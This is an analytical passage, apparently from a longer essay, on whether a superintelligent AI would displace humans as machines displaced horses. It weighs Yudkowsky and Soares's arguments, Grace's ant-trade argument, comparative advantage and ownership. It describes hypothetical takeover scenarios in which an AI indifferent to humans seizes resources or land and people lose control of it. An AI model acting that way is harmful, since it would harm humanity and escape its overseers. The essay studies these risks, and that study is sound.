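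Leaving people alone would also mean giving up some resources, but not many. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with machinery to collect its light. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. Letting it through would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to spend $77 on a goal he doesn't have.

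The argument refutes the view that the size of the solar system will protect humanity by itself. But keeping humans alive would take so little energy that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. Yudkowsky accepts this, noting that people need about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts altogether, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that a superintelligence would not care about humans even a little.

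It also depends on the superintelligence having a use for all the available sunlight. An AI that wanted a fixed amount of something might stop before using it all. Yudkowsky replies that companies would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more persistent one, because persistence helps to solve hard problems. He adds that an AI with many goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always advance. The commercial argument is plausible for AIs that companies can still replace, but the claim about goals is a guess, since nobody has built such an AI.

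### How substitution has gone so far

Horses are only one case, and others have gone differently. The figures for rubber, dogs and meat below are approximate.

| Organism's product or job | Substitute | Extent of substitution | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin from pigs and cattle | Insulin from engineered microbes | Nearly complete | Ability and supply |
| Rennet from calves | The same enzyme from engineered microbes | About 90% of the market in 2017 | Cost and supply |
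| Rubber from trees | Synthetic rubber | Slightly over half of all rubber | Ability |
| Detection dogs | Chemical sensors | Partial | Ability |
| Meat from animals | Meat from cultured cells | Far below 0.1% | Cost, and liking |
| Pet dogs | Robot dogs | Well below 1% | Liking, and ability |

Insulin shows how far substitution can go when people want only a molecule. Health Canada's *Notice* (2025) reported that no animal insulin was licensed in the United States, Australia or Europe, and that the only supplier was withdrawing it from Canada. The *Drug Discontinuation Alert* (2025) estimated that about 60 to 100 people in Canada still relied on it. The supplier planned to keep selling pork insulin cartridges in Britain, but Wockhardt UK's *Hypurin® Porcine Insulin range* (2025) describes the company as the world's last manufacturer.

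Cheesemakers curdle milk with rennet, which traditionally comes from calves' stomachs. Techniques de l'Ingénieur explains that the supply from calves could not keep up with the demand for cheese, and that makers wanted enzymes better suited to particular products. Microbes carrying the gene for the calf enzyme now supply most of the market. Makers of some cheeses, such as Parmigiano Reggiano, still have to use calf rennet because the rules that define the cheese require it.

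Drug companies and cheesemakers switched from one organism to another that engineers had altered, so neither case is quite an artefact replacing an organism. We would expect this from designers who can't yet build a cell.

Rubber trees still produce about 14 million tonnes of rubber a year, nearly half the world's supply. Natural rubber resists tearing unusually well because its long molecules line up and crystallise when it stretches, so manufacturers use it in aircraft and heavy truck tyres. Dogs also still have an advantage in detecting explosives. A machine can identify a trace of explosive on a swab, but a dog can follow the smell through a moving crowd to the person carrying it. The US Transportation Security Administration uses more than 1,000 dog teams. A better designer might make artefacts that match the organism in both cases.

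Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but companies have sold very little of it, while the world produces more than 350 million tonnes of meat a year. Growing cells in sterile tanks is expensive, and some people would refuse to eat the meat at any price. Several American states have banned it, so how much people eat will depend on the law as well as on price and taste.

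Sony sold about 150,000 of its original Aibo robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, while Americans keep roughly 90 million real dogs. Nobody has made a robot dog that is better company than a real one, so these figures don't show that people would reject it. We have good evidence that people readily switch to artefacts when they want a product, but very little about whether they would do so for companionship.

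### Valuing the thing itself

Suppose a woman has ridden a mare called Bella for twelve years. A designer offers her a machine that is safer, faster, more affectionate and cheaper to keep. She may agree that the machine is better in all these ways and still refuse it, because she wants Bella.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in an essay on conserving existing value. He argued that someone who values a thing only for the amount of value it contains should accept any replacement that contains more, while someone who values it as the particular thing it is has a reason to keep it even when a slightly better replacement is available. People also value things because of their personal connection to them, as the rider does with Bella. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify losing an existing thing.

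Every outcome near the top of this rider's preference ordering includes Bella, so replacing her with an artefact, however good, cannot produce a higher-ranked outcome. A more capable designer could still help the rider by curing Bella's lameness or building her a better stable. For this rider, the artificial horse in the second premise is impossible, because a machine that was better by *every* human preference would have to be Bella.

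Other people want a real horse rather than a machine, but don't mind which horse. The distinction affects how long a population lasts, because affection for one horse protects it for its lifetime, but people breed more horses only if they continue to want them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes economic historians who found that many farmers kept their old horses after buying machines, partly because of their bonds with them. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% as many horses and mules as farms lost. But when the old horses died, most farmers did not replace them.

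That wish can support many animals. According to the American Horse Council Foundation, Maryland owners who belong to horse associations spend about $10,000 a year on the upkeep of each recreational horse. Amish communities still travel by horse although they could buy cars. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* joked that, from a horse's point of view, the Amish are a superintelligence with the right values.

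Most uses of horses, however, were practical. Farmers wanted a field ploughed and travellers wanted to reach the next town, and most of them gave up horses when machines did the job better. Many people who ride for pleasure may also have no strong attachment to a particular animal. In Maryland, for every household that owns a horse, about 16 others take part in horse activities without owning one. Some of these people would probably be happy with an artificial horse that was safer for beginners, though others take lessons because they want to be near a real one. The second premise is therefore plausible if it means that the number of horses would fall further, but not if it means that none would remain.

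The exception would apply to a superintelligence only if it valued humans in particular, much as the Amish value a way of life with horses. A general liking for complexity, intelligence or happiness might not be enough, because the superintelligence might find something else that had more of these qualities. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds would not value the existence of minds with different aims. Soares compares this with people's indifference to titanium cubes, for which they would never set aside a galaxy, however many galaxies they filled with happy civilisations.

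The comparison explains how a mind could have complicated aims and still leave no room for humans. But "most possible minds" refers to a baseline distribution, and developers do not draw minds from it at random. They train AIs on human writing and try to select for concern about people. Yudkowsky and Soares think such training will fail if companies rush. Whether they are right depends on how training shapes an AI's aims, which we can't infer from its ability to design things.

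Being liked also doesn't guarantee a good life. People feed dogs and pay for their medical care, but they decide whether the dogs can breed and when to put them down.

### Trading with ants

A superintelligence that didn't care about people might still find it worthwhile to trade with them. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, answers the common objection that humans don't trade with ants. She argues that people would gladly do so if they could communicate with them, because ants can do things that people and their machines cannot. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks in walls and carry glue into cracks. People can't get most of this work by force, since killing ants yields only dirt and a few crumbs.

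Grace estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, so she guesses that $5 would attract them. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, they move about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she expects on the floor. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if the floor took more than nine minutes to sweep.

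Cleaning a cafeteria floor is a poor job for ants, as Grace says, and machines already do some of it. A $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day before electricity. Ants would face much less competition from machines inside a narrow pipe.

According to Grace, people can't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement. Even a very simple message would help both sides, such as telling the ants in a kitchen that they could have honey in the garden if they left. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. People could also offer to move out of the way, which might take the AI less effort than removing them.

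Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400, because the ants' ordinary behaviour is useful without any agreement. So communication is slightly less essential than Grace suggests, but the example supports her main point that a much weaker creature can have abilities worth trading for.

The ant analogy is weaker on whether people would stay useful to an AI. People would hire ants because nobody can build a robot as small, cheap and capable as an ant. A superintelligent designer might be able to build one, and Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. She expects this to take longer than people assume, since an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything people do. Her argument is a good reason to expect a period of trade, but it would end if the AI learned to make something that did people's remaining jobs for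 less.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists think trade would continue even then. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who argued in 2015 that most workers will still have useful tasks however capable robots become. They relied on the law of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if doing it means giving up less other work than somebody else would. Two parties can gain by specialising where they have a comparative advantage, even if one is better at everything.

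The essay gives the example of a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles of haulage (moving one ton 5 miles, for instance), and the tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles. The farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage.

If the tractor works alone, ploughing takes three-fifths of its day and leaves time for 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for 30. The horse is worse at both jobs, but its help is worth 10 ton-miles a day. Let $p$ be the price of a ton-mile and $c$ the daily cost of keeping the horse. The farmer gains by keeping it only if

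$$10p > c$$

At 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns $1 a day. If hay, stabling and care cost $1.20, the farmer is better off without the horse, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Yudkowsky likewise points out that the law of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. We can use it to work out who should do which job, but not whether the job will pay for the worker's food.

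Cheaper goods might help the weaker party survive by lowering the cost of keeping it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors replaced the animals that ate it, which slowed the decline of horses but did not stop it. In the discussion of the essay, its author suggests that other costs, such as shelter, vets and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. A commenter adds that horses may have become less productive off the farm because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed places to tie up horses.

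The author also sketches a model of human wages. Suppose total production is

$$Y = A_h L^{\alpha} K_h^{1-\alpha} + A_r K_r$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $K_h$ is the equipment people use and $K_r$ is equipment that works without them. $A_h$ and $A_r$ measure how productive the two methods are. Investors put their money wherever it earns most, so as automation improves, they give each worker less equipment. The wage is then proportional to

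$$A_h\left(\frac{A_h}{A_r}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

With the usual value of $\alpha = 2/3$, wages stay level if $A_h$ grows a third as fast as $A_r$. If automation improves by 10% a year and the technology people use improves by 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year. Everyone still has a job in this model, but wages eventually become too low to buy food. The model leaves out work that customers want a human to do, so it may understate wages in some jobs.

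*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* raises a different difficulty, which is that trade is guaranteed to leave both sides no worse off only if both can refuse it. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, but either can refuse and make both for itself. Horses could not refuse, because their owners could make them work or send them to slaughter. A superintelligence that could take people's land would not have to offer them a price that left them better off.

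Which of the two replies applies depends on whether people keep secure ownership of land and machines. If they do, they could live on rent or grow their own food when wages were too low, and nobody else would have to pay to support them. Without that ownership, a wage below the cost of food could be fatal.

The strongest defence of human workers raises the same question of ownership. The essay *what about the horses* addresses the objection that horses also had a comparative advantage. A summary in *agi will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons why people might fare better than horses did: humans and AIs are less interchangeable than horses and engines were, people can use new technology and capital, and people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on what others produce.

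The point about technology is partly wrong about horses, since a horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. Ownership is the more important difference, because horses did not own tractors. But the ownership argument assumes that people stay in control of the AIs, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. A reader also objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, and the author agreed.

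### When the designer serves human preferences

Suppose that the superintelligent designer works for riders and makes whatever they would most like. It could replace horses only if a better riding horse is possible and the designer can find it and make it at a price people will pay. This would not depend on whether an AI cares about humans in particular, wants all the sunlight, or finds human labour worth the cost of food.

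This version is also easier to support because each person judges the result. The rider who loves Bella can turn the machine down without undermining the claim that it would serve most other riders better. There is some historical evidence too, since millions of people switched from horses to cars for transport even though cars had few of a horse's other qualities. A more capable designer with the same customers could presumably satisfy more of the wishes that cars left unmet.

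Other people's choices can still leave someone worse off. The Canadians who relied on pork insulin did not choose to give it up, and a rider in 1950 had fewer places to tie up a horse because the neighbours had bought cars. The horse's preferences count only to the extent that people care about them. A designer that served everybody's preferences, including those of small minorities, would have to take such losses into account. It might well go on making pork insulin for a hundred people, since a sufficiently capable designer could make small batches cheaply.
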